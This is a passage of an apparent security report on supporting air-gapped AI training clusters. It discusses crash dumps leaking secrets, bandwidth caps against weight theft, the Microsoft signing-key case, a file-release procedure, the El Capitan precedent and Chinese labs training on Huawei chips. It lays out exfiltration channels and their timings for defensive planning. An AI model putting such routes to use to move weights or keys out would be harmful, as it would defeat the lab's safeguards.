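Engineers can tell Nvidia's software to leave memory out of the dump, and Kaichao You recommends this for large models. The smaller file can still reveal details of the program. In one of You's examples, the file included the name of the function that crashed and showed that the program had launched 40,960 blocks of 128 threads. At 16 bytes per thread, the array is exactly 83,886,080 bytes. In a debugging guide, zdevito (2022) also uses a GPU dump to list a kernel's machine instructions and the values in its registers. Leaving out the memory therefore doesn't protect a secret kernel. The default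 file name also includes the machine's name, according to NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API*.

### Why a bandwidth cap protects weights but not keys

The SL5 draft puts the hardware cap on data leaving a weight enclave under control SC-7(10). The cap is meant to work even if an attacker has taken over the software inside undetected. One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, so at the earlier example's cap of one million bits a second, the weights would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, to leave.

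| What leaves | Assumed size | Time at 1 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 TB | 93 days |
| The same weights at a quarter of the size | 250 GB | 23 days |
| One accelerator's full memory | 192 GB | 18 days |
| A million lines of source code | 40 MB | 5 minutes |
| A cryptographic key | 32 bytes | Under a thousandth of a second |

The second row matters because a thief could store each weight less precisely and still have a useful model. The lab should therefore base the cap on the smallest version worth stealing. A cap of about 63 kilobits a second would make the 250 GB version take a year to steal.

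A cap that low could interfere with normal work. Thiergart and colleagues assume that the model is much larger than anything that needs to leave the enclave, and want other controls where it isn't. They suggest saving bandwidth by summarising results inside the enclave or removing a model's written reasoning from its answers. No practical cap could stop a key or a short description of an algorithm from leaking, because any link that can carry a useful answer can carry those. The draft therefore also calls for monitoring, including checks for data hidden inside ordinary files.

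The cap also doesn't apply to a drive that someone carries out. At 500 MB a second, copying a 192 GB dump takes less than seven minutes. The lab could set a separate size limit for support files. If it released seven files a week, each no larger than 1 MB, one terabyte would take about 2,700 years to leave. But a 1 MB file can hold 25,000 lines of code, so someone still has to read each file.

### Microsoft's stolen signing key

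The best-known secret said to have leaked through a crash dump is a Microsoft signing key, but that explanation remains unproven. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China used the stolen key to forge the digital tokens that show a user has logged in. They got into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary.

That September, Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) described how the theft had probably happened. A signing system crashed in April 2021 and saved a crash dump that should have excluded the key, but a timing error caused the key to be included. Staff moved the dump from an isolated network to a debugging system on the company's internet-connected network, and automated scans missed the key. The hackers later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that system.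 Microsoft no longer had logs that could show whether they had copied the dump.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US government panel, found no evidence for this account. Microsoft told the board in November 2023 that it had found no dump containing the key, but didn't correct its public statement until 12 March 2024. Microsoft had considered 46 hypotheses, and the board concluded that the company still didn't know how or when the hackers got the key. Microsoft's leading hypothesis remains that staff errors let the key leave the secure system and that the hackers found it in a debugging environment.

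The case therefore shows why Microsoft couldn't rule out that a dump leaked the key, though it doesn't prove that one did. Microsoft now forbids moving dumps out of the signing system, but it didn't in 2021. The investigation also found limits in the software that scans for credentials, so a lab shouldn't release a file just because a scan found nothing.

The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021, a month before the crash. According to the board, the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys. An AI lab could limit the damage from a leak by replacing keys on a schedule, and immediately if a crash dump leaves a machine that held them.

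### Intercepted error reports

Spies can also intercept support data on its way to the vendor. *NSA Collects MS Windows Error Information* (Schneier, 2017) quotes a 2013 article in the German magazine Der Spiegel about how the US National Security Agency did this. When a targeted computer crashed and Windows offered to report the problem to Microsoft, the agency's hackers received an automatic alert. They could then pick the report out of the internet traffic the agency was collecting.

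The crash reports weren't encrypted at the time. According to SiliconANGLE (2014), they could reveal flaws that malware might exploit and which devices someone had plugged in. A security researcher told eWeek, in *NSA Sifted Crash Dump Data in Search of App Vulnerabilities*, that a typical organisation sends enough reports over time to give a "blueprint" of its vulnerable programs. A lab should therefore judge what each new file could reveal when combined with everything it has already sent.

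Der Spiegel thought the method had little practical importance. Microsoft said the reports contained limited information and that it gave no government "direct or unfettered access" to customers' data (CBS News' *Microsoft responds to report NSA snooped in Windows*). A former Microsoft employee told Schneier that Windows now encrypts the reports. But encryption in transit doesn't protect the copy the vendor keeps. A chip maker's support system may hold fault reports from many AI labs, so it would be an attractive target for a state.

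### A procedure for releasing a file

The safest support file comes from a machine that never held any secrets. A lab could use the following procedure:

1. A reviewer clears a short written description of the fault and passes it to an engineer outside the air gap.
2. The engineer reproduces the fault on an unclassified twin, a machine with the same hardware and software but no secret data. The US nuclear weapons laboratories use such twins.
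3. The engineer reduces the fault to a small test program, with random numbers instead of weights and dimensions that the real model doesn't use.
4. The engineer creates the support file on the twin and removes machine names, addresses, account names and file paths.
5. Software searches the file for keys, and then a reviewer who knows the lab's secrets reads it.
6. A release officer who doesn't report to the research managers approves or refuses the request.
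7. A member of staff sends the file from an account that doesn't identify the isolated site.
8. The lab logs the file's hash, the recipient, the reason and everyone who approved it.

Reducing the fault to a small test program also helps the vendor, whose engineers can run it themselves. Kaichao You describes a vLLM crash caused by two unequal dimensions in a model's attention code, which relates words to one another. The error message pointed to an unrelated communication function. Once engineers knew the cause, they could have reproduced the crash with any two unequal numbers. The test program would still have shown that someone was using a model with unequal dimensions, so a reviewer would have had to decide whether that was a secret.

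The twin won't reproduce every fault. The driver bug in the earlier example would cause about four hangs a day on the full cluster, but would take 125 days on average to appear on a twin with eight servers. Some network faults appear only in very large jobs. When the twin can't reproduce a fault, the lab may have to release data from the real cluster. Staff should then build a new file containing only the fields the vendor needs, with rounded times and sizes, because someone deleting secrets from a full log could miss one.

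A separate identity works best for public forums and open-source projects. It is less useful for a warranty claim, because the vendor knows which customer bought each serial number. The lab and the vendor could instead agree on a code name for the site and have only a few named support staff handle its cases.

Requests for replacement hardware need special care because they can reveal what the lab was running. If NVIDIA's diagnostic test finds no fault, the company asks what application was running, how it failed and how to reproduce the problem. An accelerator that silently corrupts training may pass the test, so the lab would have to answer these questions. It could name the synthetic test program instead of its training code if the test program fails in the same way.

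The reviews needn't take much time. If one in ten of the example cluster's 66 weekly interruptions led to a support request, and a reviewer and a release officer each spent two hours on every request, they would together spend about 26 hours a week. Someone would still need to be on duty at night to approve urgent requests, or a stalled training run might have to wait until morning.

### Sending a file or bringing in an engineer

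If the fault depends on the real weights, the lab can bring a vetted vendor engineer to the machine. Nvidia's software has a setting that stops the GPU when a kernel crashes and keeps its memory intact until someone attaches a debugger. The engineer can then examine the full memory without creating a file that might leave the site.

An engineer on site can't memorise a terabyte of weights but could easily remember a new training method, and might later work for a rival. A small synthetic file can leave the method out. On-site engineers are therefore better for faults that require a memory dump, and synthetic files are better for faults in code that reveals how the lab trains its models. If a fault involves both, the lab could let the engineer inspect the crashed kernel but not the training code around it.

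A file can go out the same day if reviewers are available, while vetting a new engineer can take eight months. But a file often leads to more questions, and each answer needs its own review, whereas an engineer at the machine can try ten ideas in an afternoon.

### What requests reveal without any files

Downloads can reveal a lab's plans. If the lab's account downloads drivers for a new accelerator, the vendor can guess that the lab is about to use it. Requests for video libraries suggest a video model, and an urgent download late at night suggests that something has broken. The package index or vendor portal can record these requests, and so can anyone who breaks into it.

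The lab can hide much of what its downloads reveal by downloading on a fixed schedule and fetching more than it needs. The staging machine could download several thousand popular packages every week and delete those that nobody requested. The extra packages would never cross the air gap, so they wouldn't expose researchers to more malicious code. An unusual package would still stand out, so the lab could fetch it through an unrelated account.

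An engineer can reveal as much by asking a question as by sending a file. Asking why NCCL stalls above 30,000 accelerators, for example, discloses the approximate size of the cluster. The engineer could ask about "large jobs" instead, but the answer will often be vague too.

The lab can't avoid asking Nvidia about a fault by searching Nvidia's bug records itself. In the Nvidia forum thread *How can I search for dupe bugs before filing my own?*, one participant explains that only Nvidia's staff and the person who filed a bug can see it, because customers rely on confidentiality. A large customer could negotiate a regular export of known faults, with other customers' details removed. The lab's staff could then search it inside the air gap without revealing to Nvidia which fault they were looking for.

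A patch sent to an open-source project reveals more than its code, because Git records the author's name, email address and local time zone with each change. Maintainers may ask which hardware showed the fault and how to test the fix, and the answers can disclose more than the patch. An engineer outside the gap should write the patch from the cleared description of the fault, test it on the twin and answer questions only about that machine.

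## How the US nuclear weapons laboratories support El Capitan

The closest precedent for an air-gapped AI cluster is El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California that runs classified simulations of nuclear weapons. Livermore shares it with the other two US weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia. According to ScienceBlog's *El Capitan supercomputer dominates three global rankings*, it has more than 44,000 AMD processing units, about a third more than the number of accelerators in the example cluster. Each unit combines a CPU and a GPU that share memory.

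El Capitan cost $600 million to build, according to Live Science's *World's fastest supercomputer 'El Capitan' goes online*. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists its speed on a standard test as 1.809 exaflops, about 1.8 billion billion calculations a second. El Capitan was the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2024 and ranked second in November 2026, behind China's LineShine, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

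### From joint design to the classified network

Livermore moved El Capitan to its classified network in March 2025, five years after the laboratories and their suppliers began adapting software for it. The dates below come mainly from Livermore's completion report, *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | The laboratories, HPE and AMD start a joint Center of Excellence |
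| 2021 | Livermore begins installing small test systems |
| November 2022 | Vendor and laboratory staff begin regular in-person work on the codes |
| March to May 2024 | HPE delivers and installs the computing hardware |
| June 2024 | Administrators get access, followed by the first users on an open network |
| October 2024 | Livermore formally accepts the machine |
| March 2025 | El Capitan moves to the classified network |

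The Center of Excellence had to prepare the laboratories' simulation programs for a machine that didn't exist yet. Developers reported bugs and requested features through a shared issue tracker. Sandia Lab News' *The road to El Capitan and El Dorado* explains that security rules prevented developers from sending the vendors complete examples of failing code. They had to describe each problem in words to engineers who had never met them and didn't know the programs.

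The laboratories got around part of this difficulty by holding hackathons where HPE and AMD engineers sat with the teams that wrote the codes. From November 2022 they planned four a year, two at Sandia and two at Livermore. More than 50 developers took part in the Sandia hackathons. If Livermore's were as large and each lasted three days, the four events would have taken about 600 person-days a year, equivalent to fewer than three full-time jobs. The laboratories describe the hackathons as a great success but haven't said how many faults they resolved.

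Auten and Epperly report in *The Road to El Capitan*, a series of articles published by Livermore, that problems raised through the centre led the vendors to update their software. HPE also made its programming tools behave more like those on other Linux systems. The project included some nonrecurring engineering, which is one-off development work that a customer pays a supplier to do.

Livermore installed five small test systems so that staff could try the operating system, network and storage before the main delivery. One of them, Hetchy, received the first prototype of a new HPE storage unit nicknamed the Rabbit. The compilers were also new to Livermore, and its staff and the vendors fixed a number of faults in them. But staff used most of the test systems for communication tests on only one or a few servers, so testing at larger scales had to wait for El Capitan.

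El Capitan then spent up to nine months on an open network with real users. Teams ran at least three large unclassified simulation programs, one of them on 4,096 servers. Another, called Ares, ran four times as fast on 2,048 servers as it had on 4,096 servers of Livermore's previous flagship, Sierra. Livermore's engineers also programmed the scheduler to detect faulty hardware and stop sending it jobs. During this period, vendor engineers could have examined a crash without anyone first clearing the files for release.

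El Capitan took about a year to go from the first hardware delivery to the classified network, while the SL5 plan gives an AI company six months to isolate its cluster. Six months isn't necessarily too short for a cluster the company already runs, because most of the debugging would be done. The deadline would be much harder to meet with new hardware, because the company would have to debug the machine and the isolation at the same time.

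An HPE field engineer, Jonathan Gutierrez, stayed at Livermore to help with daily operations under the resident arrangement described earlier. He had previously worked at both of Sandia's main sites, so he already knew how the weapons laboratories work.

### What the unclassified sister machines are for

Livermore kept two related systems, Tuolumne and RZAdams, outside the classified network when El Capitan moved onto it. Sandia has another, El Dorado, which is smaller than El Capitan but has the same architecture. Scientists use machines like these for unclassified research, so they are useful even when nobody needs them for support work.

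They can also serve as unclassified twins of the kind described earlier. If an engineer can reproduce an El Capitan crash on Tuolumne, AMD can see the error messages and even the memory contents.

A large sister machine makes rare faults much easier to find. If the example cluster had a twin a tenth of its size, with about 410 servers, the driver bug in the earlier examples would appear every two and a half days, compared with every 125 days on an eight-server twin. The larger twin would need nearly 3,300 accelerators, which few companies would buy only for debugging. An AI lab could justify the purchase by also using it for work the lab didn't mind exposing, such as testing published methods or serving older models.

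The laboratories also keep the testing of updates separate from the debugging of programs. Livermore planned to try new software on Hetchy before installing it on El Capitan, which keeps failed updates from affecting users of the larger machines.

### The laboratories' own software

El Capitan runs the Tri-Lab Operating System Stack (TOSS), which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory builds from Red Hat Enterprise Linux for all three laboratories. Nearly all of Livermore's large computers use TOSS, according to the laboratory, but El Capitan is the first of the three laboratories' most advanced systems to do so. An administrator called at night therefore works on a familiar system. The laboratories also decide for themselves when to release a new version and how to test it.

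Trent D'Hooge, who leads El Capitan's system software, said this choice would let Livermore run the machine for at least ten years. El Capitan currently runs TOSS 4, which is based on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8, whose ten years of support end in 2029. El Capitan came online in 2024, so ten years of use would extend about five years past the end of that support, and Livermore will probably have to move it to a newer version of Red Hat's system. Having its own distribution lets Livermore plan that change, but it still depends on Red Hat.

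Many users install scientific software with Spack, a package manager that a Livermore computer scientist created more than a decade ago. Spack works out which versions of a program's dependencies are compatible and builds them for a particular machine. It can store finished builds in a cache, so other users don't have to compile the same software. It can also build packages offline from a mirror of their source code. Livermore doesn't appear to have published how it fills such mirrors on its classified network or how old their contents are.

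Livermore also wrote El Capitan's scheduler, Flux. The lab had earlier led the development of Slurm, the scheduler many AI clusters use, but found that Slurm's design limited the number and complexity of jobs. Flux lets a large job run its own scheduler within its allocated resources, so a workflow that mixes simulations with thousands of small AI tasks can manage those tasks without overloading the main scheduler.

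When thousands of servers start the same program, they all search the shared file system for the same libraries and Python files, a problem that also affects large AI jobs. Another Livermore tool, Spindle, copies the files to storage near each server so that each server reads its own copy. El Capitan is the first system to use Spindle by default, and LeGendre and Bertsch report that Spindle's developers tuned it for AI work.

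The laboratories keep their weapons software secret but share much of the software it runs on. Spack and Flux are open source, so outsiders can find bugs and contribute fixes, and TOSS's developers send their changes upstream whenever they can. An AI lab can't separate secret software from shareable software as easily, since even a fast compute kernel may be secret, but it could publish its scheduler and packaging tools without revealing much.

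The laboratories depend on HPE and AMD for the software closest to the hardware. HPE supplies compilers, AMD's ROCm software and HPE's own version of MPI, the standard way for scientific programs to exchange data between servers. Livermore adds scripts called compiler wrappers that correct common mistakes and work around known bugs. Users can bypass the wrappers to reproduce a fault in the vendor's original tools, which helps when reporting it to HPE.

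Livermore also prefers to have two versions of critical software, so users can switch if one has a bug. For example, it supports more than one version of MPI. This has become less effective for compilers, because most vendors now base theirs on the open-source project LLVM, and a bug in LLVM may affect both compilers. An AI lab that kept two frameworks as a precaution would have the same problem if both relied on cuBLAS.

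### How updates get in and files get out

In slides from 2023, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory described monthly security releases for TOSS, with every package digitally signed. If each release goes straight onto El Capitan, a fix would wait an average of about 15 days for the next release, plus time for testing and installation. Livermore doesn't seem to have published how soon its classified machines receive each release, or how it handles emergencies between releases.

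Users can send files into the classified network over an electronic one-way link. A file transfer guide from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes the link as much faster than having computer operators carry tapes. The guide covers users' files, so system updates may take another route. Still, one of the most sensitive computing sites in the US accepts a permanent inward link, and an SL5 lab's security chief might cite that precedent when deciding whether to allow a data diode.

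There is no such link in the other direction, so files leave by tape. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's review instructions allow only text. Only designated staff may submit a file, and two trained reviewers must examine it. The reviewers must reject any binary file, which would rule out a memory dump and the part of Nvidia's bug report that only Nvidia can read.

The laboratories have also started to share more of their classified computing. In 2025 they launched the Enterprise Secure Network Hub, a central environment for weapons design across several sites, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports that Livermore hosts its main data centre. The outer SL5 Network could similarly link several offices, letting them share one import process and one software mirror. But malicious code that got through the import process could then reach every office.

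### AI on classified machines

The best-documented use of AI on the laboratories' classified computers is at Los Alamos. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, which has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, runs OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. Researchers from all three laboratories share Venado. Because the model was already finished, one delivery by hand was enough. OpenAI staff arrived with armed guards in May 2025, carrying the model's weights in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*.

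Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand for the model, o3, was immediately overwhelming and that people came to depend on it surprisingly quickly. That is encouraging for an air-gapped lab hoping to replace outside assistants with its own models. However, o3 came out in April 2025 and is now far behind the best models, and Los Alamos's announcement includes no schedule for replacing it.

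Venado also started on an open network, where scientists used it for about a year after it opened in April 2024. Los Alamos had always planned to move it off that network, but the move cut off several research projects. An AI lab that debugged its cluster on an open network would need somewhere else to continue the work it had started there.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) said El Capitan would support AI assistants trained on classified data, as well as AI tools for designing parts and discovering materials. These plans went beyond running a finished model, but training the assistants could mean fine-tuning an existing model rather than building one from scratch.

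The laboratories are adding more computers. Livermore's new Lynx cluster was in production for nuclear stockpile work by June 2026, according to Nextgov's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* (2026). Los Alamos has ordered larger systems, Mission and Vision, which HPE will build with Nvidia's Vera processors and Rubin accelerators. The laboratory says Mission will run only classified work. Vision will support basic science, and Nvidia expects scientists to train models and test methods there before moving to more consequential work.

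Los Alamos is preparing for Mission and Vision much as Livermore did for El Capitan. It unveiled the machines in autumn 2025 and expected its first Vera server, for a test bed, in summer 2026. A small part of Mission, called Starlight, was due later that year. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) puts full deployment in 2027 and 2028. Rubin accelerators first shipped in 2026, so Los Alamos will receive most of its hardware after some commercial buyers have theirs.

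### How well the comparison holds for frontier training

El Capitan shows that a large accelerator cluster can do demanding work in isolation with closed vendor software. It is less useful as a guide to how often the software that runs on top of it can change. Some of the laboratories' simulation programs contain millions of lines written over 40 years. Their developers keep improving them, but the physics and the purpose stay much the same. The developers can spend years adapting a program to one machine because they will still use it on the next.

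AI researchers, by contrast, might abandon a training method after a month. Monthly operating-system updates would probably suit an AI cluster, since drivers and Linux change slowly there too, but PyTorch, vLLM and the researchers' own tools would need a faster way onto the cluster. The laboratories may soon have the same need. Nextgov's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* (2025) reported that in January 2025 a Livermore official guaranteed that the lab's AI researchers would be doing "things we don't know about today" within two years.

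An AI lab would also need to procure hardware faster. The nuclear laboratories spent about four years preparing before El Capitan's hardware arrived, twice the gap between Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin generations. An AI lab that waited that long after choosing a chip would fall far behind, so it would have to start working with the manufacturer while the chip was still in design, as Los Alamos did with Vera, and prepare for several generations at once. Vox reports that Los Alamos is also replacing its supercomputers sooner, after three to five years instead of five or six.

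AI companies also expand much faster. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing power added worldwide each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. The total now equals more than 15 million Nvidia H100 accelerators. If one of El Capitan's processing units counts as roughly one H100, the whole machine is about 0.3% of that total. A lab that adds a new cluster every few months couldn't give each one a nine-month open trial without leaving a large part of its computing outside the air gap.

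An AI lab's larger budget would help it negotiate with vendors, though. The weapons laboratories got HPE and AMD to change their products and send engineers for years by buying a $600 million machine. Nevo expects a full-scale secure AI site to cost tens of billions of dollars, so a company building one could reasonably ask for more.

El Capitan is similar in size to the example cluster but smaller than the largest AI systems, such as those of 100,000 accelerators for which Meta designed its software. Flux manages many jobs of different sizes on El Capitan, so a failed server may stop only one of them, whereas the same failure could halt a training run that fills a whole cluster. El Capitan's record therefore provides little evidence of how well an isolated team would cope if one enormous job were interrupted several times a day.

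The suppliers' staff may be the hardest part of this arrangement to copy. Brick Stephenson, an HPE director on the El Capitan project, worked at Livermore as a field engineer in the 1970s before joining Cray, a supercomputer company that HPE later bought. Another HPE manager, Keith Shields, had nearly 30 years in the field and a father who had worked at the laboratory. Chris Brady, HPE's system architect, postponed retirement to finish the machine. An AI company can hire experienced people, but it can't quickly create a group of suppliers' engineers who have known its staff, programs and security rules for decades.

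## What happened when vendor support was withdrawn

The weapons laboratories have worked with some of their suppliers' engineers for decades, but Chinese AI labs and the US Defense Department have each had to manage without an important supplier. Since October 2022, US export controls have limited which Nvidia and AMD chips Chinese labs can buy and how much support they can get for them. In 2026 the Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's models on its classified networks. Neither case involved an air-gapped lab. The Chinese labs kept their internet connection, and the Pentagon was replacing finished models, not training new ones.

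### What US export controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, sets the controls. Its latest rule on AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. They also need one to send chips anywhere in the world if they know a data centre will use them to provide a lot of computing to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators would reach it.

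BIS does grant licences. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes approvals from December 2025 to May 2026 for enough Nvidia and AMD chips to fill the example cluster 27 times. The records are marked "Approved, not shipped", so they don't show how many chips arrived.

| What a Chinese lab might want | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Advanced Nvidia or AMD chips | The exporter needs a licence |
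| Rented chips in another country | The chip exporter needs a licence if the data centre will exceed the threshold |
| Repairs | Illegal for anyone who knows that the chip was exported unlawfully |
| Help from the vendor's engineers | Unpublished technical information can need a licence |
| Nvidia's public drivers and CUDA | Free to download |
| PyTorch, vLLM and other published code | Generally outside the controls |

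The controls can apply to engineers' support work because US export law covers unpublished "technology", which it defines to include information needed to install, maintain or repair a product. A vendor's engineer might therefore need a licence to explain a fault that no public manual covers.

Independent workshops have taken over some of the repairs. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen Chinese companies specialised in fixing Nvidia AI chips, including models that US rules barred from China. One company repaired up to 500 chips a month, more than ten times the example cluster's assumed failure rate of 10 a week. It could test them under realistic conditions in a room that held 256 servers. An isolated lab might likewise repair some of its own circuit boards and so have to destroy fewer accelerators.

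### DeepSeek on Nvidia and Huawei chips

DeepSeek's best-known work on restricted hardware used the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between accelerators. BIS blocked further sales in October 2023. In its December 2024 technical report on V3, DeepSeek said it had trained the model on 2,048 H800s in 2.8 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days.

DeepSeek's engineers designed the software around the slow links. They set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks to move data while the others calculated. They wrote some of that code in PTX, the intermediate code that CUDA compiles to, to control the hardware more precisely. They also limited how many servers each piece of text was sent to.

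This is good evidence that a skilled lab can get a lot of performance from ageing Nvidia chips, but weaker evidence that it can do so without the vendor. The H800 was legal when Nvidia sold it, so Nvidia could have helped, and DeepSeek had Nvidia's public drivers, libraries and documentation throughout.

Moving to another company's chips seems to have been much harder. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend AI accelerators. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but they couldn't complete a successful training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and used Huawei's chips for inference. The newspaper's sources were unnamed, and DeepSeek hasn't published its own account, so it is hard to tell how much of the trouble came from the chips, the links between them or the software.

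DeepSeek's later work on inference is much better documented. In December 2026 it published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), the system already handles substantial customer traffic. In a two-hour sample, it produced about 138 tokens a second per request, although most of the input was already cached.

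DeepSeek may soon try again to train on Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a Chinese newspaper's report, which cites several industry sources. The training is expected in 2027, according to Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026). DeepSeek doesn't appear to have confirmed the plan.

### What labs have trained on Chinese chips

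Other organisations have completed training runs on Chinese chips. The table separates what they published from what journalists learned elsewhere.

| Date | Model and size | Chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Huawei's Pangu Ultra, 135 billion weights | 8,192 Ascend | Huawei's paper |
| May 2025 | Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE, 718 billion | About 6,000 Ascend | Huawei's paper |
| January 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-Image, 16 billion | Ascend, number not given | Zhipu's announcement |
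| June 2026 | Meituan's LongCat-2.0, 1.6 trillion | More than 50,000 Chinese chips | Meituan, but the press identified them as Ascend |
| June 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion, later training only | At least 1,000 Ascend 910C | Shenzhen's government and a research paper |
| November 2026 | China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview, 285 billion | 8,192 Ascend 910C | Press report on the researchers' work |
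| 2027, planned | DeepSeek V5, size unknown | Ascend 950 | Unnamed industry sources |

Researchers redesigned China Telecom's model to suit Huawei's chips, according to Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (2026). An isolated lab with older accelerators could do the same, but would then have fewer model designs to choose from.

LongCat-2.0 is the most important case because it was a full pretraining run at close to frontier size. On 17 June 2026, Shen (2026) wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that none of China's top models were known to have been pretrained on Chinese chips. Thirteen days later, Meituan, a food-delivery company, released LongCat-2.0. Shen (2026) notes in *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* that Meituan didn't name its chip supplier. The company said it used HCCL, Huawei's counterpart to NCCL.

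*美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that, according to Meituan, the run lasted over a month and processed more than 35 trillion tokens without a rollback. A cluster of that size would almost certainly have had hardware crashes, so "without a rollback" probably means that the engineers never had to undo training because of bad results.

Meituan's team had been working on Chinese chips since 2023 and took about three years to reach this result. The chips had less memory than Nvidia's and moved data more slowly. The engineers wrote their own kernels for several parts of the model and rewrote some basic ones to make the arithmetic more accurate. As 凤凰网 points out, a lab using Nvidia chips could usually have got such kernels ready-made.

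Such work can take many people. In an earlier project, begun in 2023, Huawei and the speech-technology company iFlytek set out to train large models entirely on Chinese hardware and software. Huawei committed several hundred people, and at the peak more than 1,000 engineers were working on it at iFlytek's headquarters, according to 凤凰网. The first cluster had about 10,000 Ascend chips, or roughly ten per engineer.

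Few isolated labs could admit that many outsiders. If 1,000 visiting engineers each worked 40 hours a week in an SL5 lab's Red Zone, and one escort could watch two of them, the lab would need 500 escorts. The earlier estimate for routine vendor work on the example cluster was about five escorts. A lab should therefore finish any move to an unfamiliar kind of chip before it closes the air gap.

### How much tuning the software needed

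The clearest measurements come from further training of a finished model, not from pretraining. Feng (2026) reports in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Huawei and three research institutions in Shenzhen retrained all the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Ascend 910C chips. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute described the work in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026).

The team started with a publicly available recipe for training the model on Ascend chips. It worked, but the model's calculations used only 11.67% of the chips' theoretical speed. Tuning raised this to 34.22%. At 11.67%, the example cluster's 32,768 accelerators would do only as much work as about 11,200 running at 34.22%.

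Before tuning, the chips spent 52.2% of their working time exchanging data. Kernels for sparse attention, which saves work by relating each word to only some of the others, took up about a quarter of the remaining time, mostly because the chips were fetching scattered data instead of calculating. The engineers changed how they divided the model between chips, combined some kernels and built an AI agent, AuraKernel, to speed up other kernels.

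Huawei belonged to the Shenzhen team, so the result doesn't show how far the other institutions would have got alone.

### CANN and the port of PyTorch

CANN is Huawei's alternative to the CUDA software layer. It includes a compiler, a runtime, libraries of ready-made kernels and HCCL. Developers can write new kernels in Ascend C, Huawei's version of C++ for its Ascend chips.

In August 2025 Huawei said it would open CANN to outside developers. The next month it promised to publish most of the code by the end of the year. For the compiler and the chip's virtual instruction set, it promised only to open the interfaces that other programs use to connect to them. An isolated lab would therefore still depend on Huawei to fix bugs in the compiler.

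Huawei connects PyTorch to CANN through an adapter called torch_npu. PyTorch chooses the code for each operation based on which device holds the data. The adapter uses a slot that PyTorch reserves for devices its own developers don't support, so when a program multiplies two matrices on an Ascend chip, PyTorch runs Huawei's version of the operation.

Most ordinary model code therefore needs few changes. The adapter can redirect many commands written for Nvidia chips. But custom CUDA kernels won't run, so engineers have to rewrite them for Ascend. Each version of the adapter works only with certain versions of PyTorch and CANN, so Ascend users have their own compatibility matrix to manage.

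Huawei doesn't have to maintain a private fork of PyTorch to support its chips because torch_npu is a separate package. Huawei took a similar approach with vLLM by contributing a plug-in mechanism to the public project, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times.

DeepSeek filled some of the remaining gaps on 30 September 2026, when it released Ascend support for six software projects, including its libraries for matrix multiplication and for sending data between chips. One of the six, TileLang, is a language for writing kernels that run on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, argue that neither company could manage alone. DeepSeek can't buy all the computing it needs, and Huawei has no frontier lab of its own to prove that its chips can train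 leading models.

Shan and Patel call Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028, which would be a quick recovery from the failed run of 2025. The Shenzhen results are a reason for some caution. As recently as this summer, public software reached only a third of the achievable speed, although those tests used an older chip than the Ascend 950.

### Why the Chinese labs had an easier problem

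Chinese labs lost access to some hardware and vendor help, but they could still download each PyTorch release on the day it came out. They could also read public bug reports, ask questions and publish code for others to improve. By contrast, Nvidia would still be willing to help an air-gapped lab, but the lab's isolation would make it hard to bring in Nvidia's engineers and updates.

The Chinese experience therefore mainly shows what a lab's own engineers can do when the vendor isn't available. DeepSeek could tune Nvidia chips with public tools, and Meituan could write kernels that it would otherwise have taken from a vendor's library. Their experience is weak evidence of how either company would have managed with weekly software deliveries.

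The successful runs on Ascend chips depended on Huawei's software, and several also had help from Huawei's engineers. These projects replaced a distant supplier with a closer one, so they don't show that a lab can do without a vendor altogether. A lab that bought a second make of accelerator as a precaution would need to keep using it for real work. Otherwise, the software might take years to catch up when the lab needed it.

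### The Pentagon's move away from Anthropic

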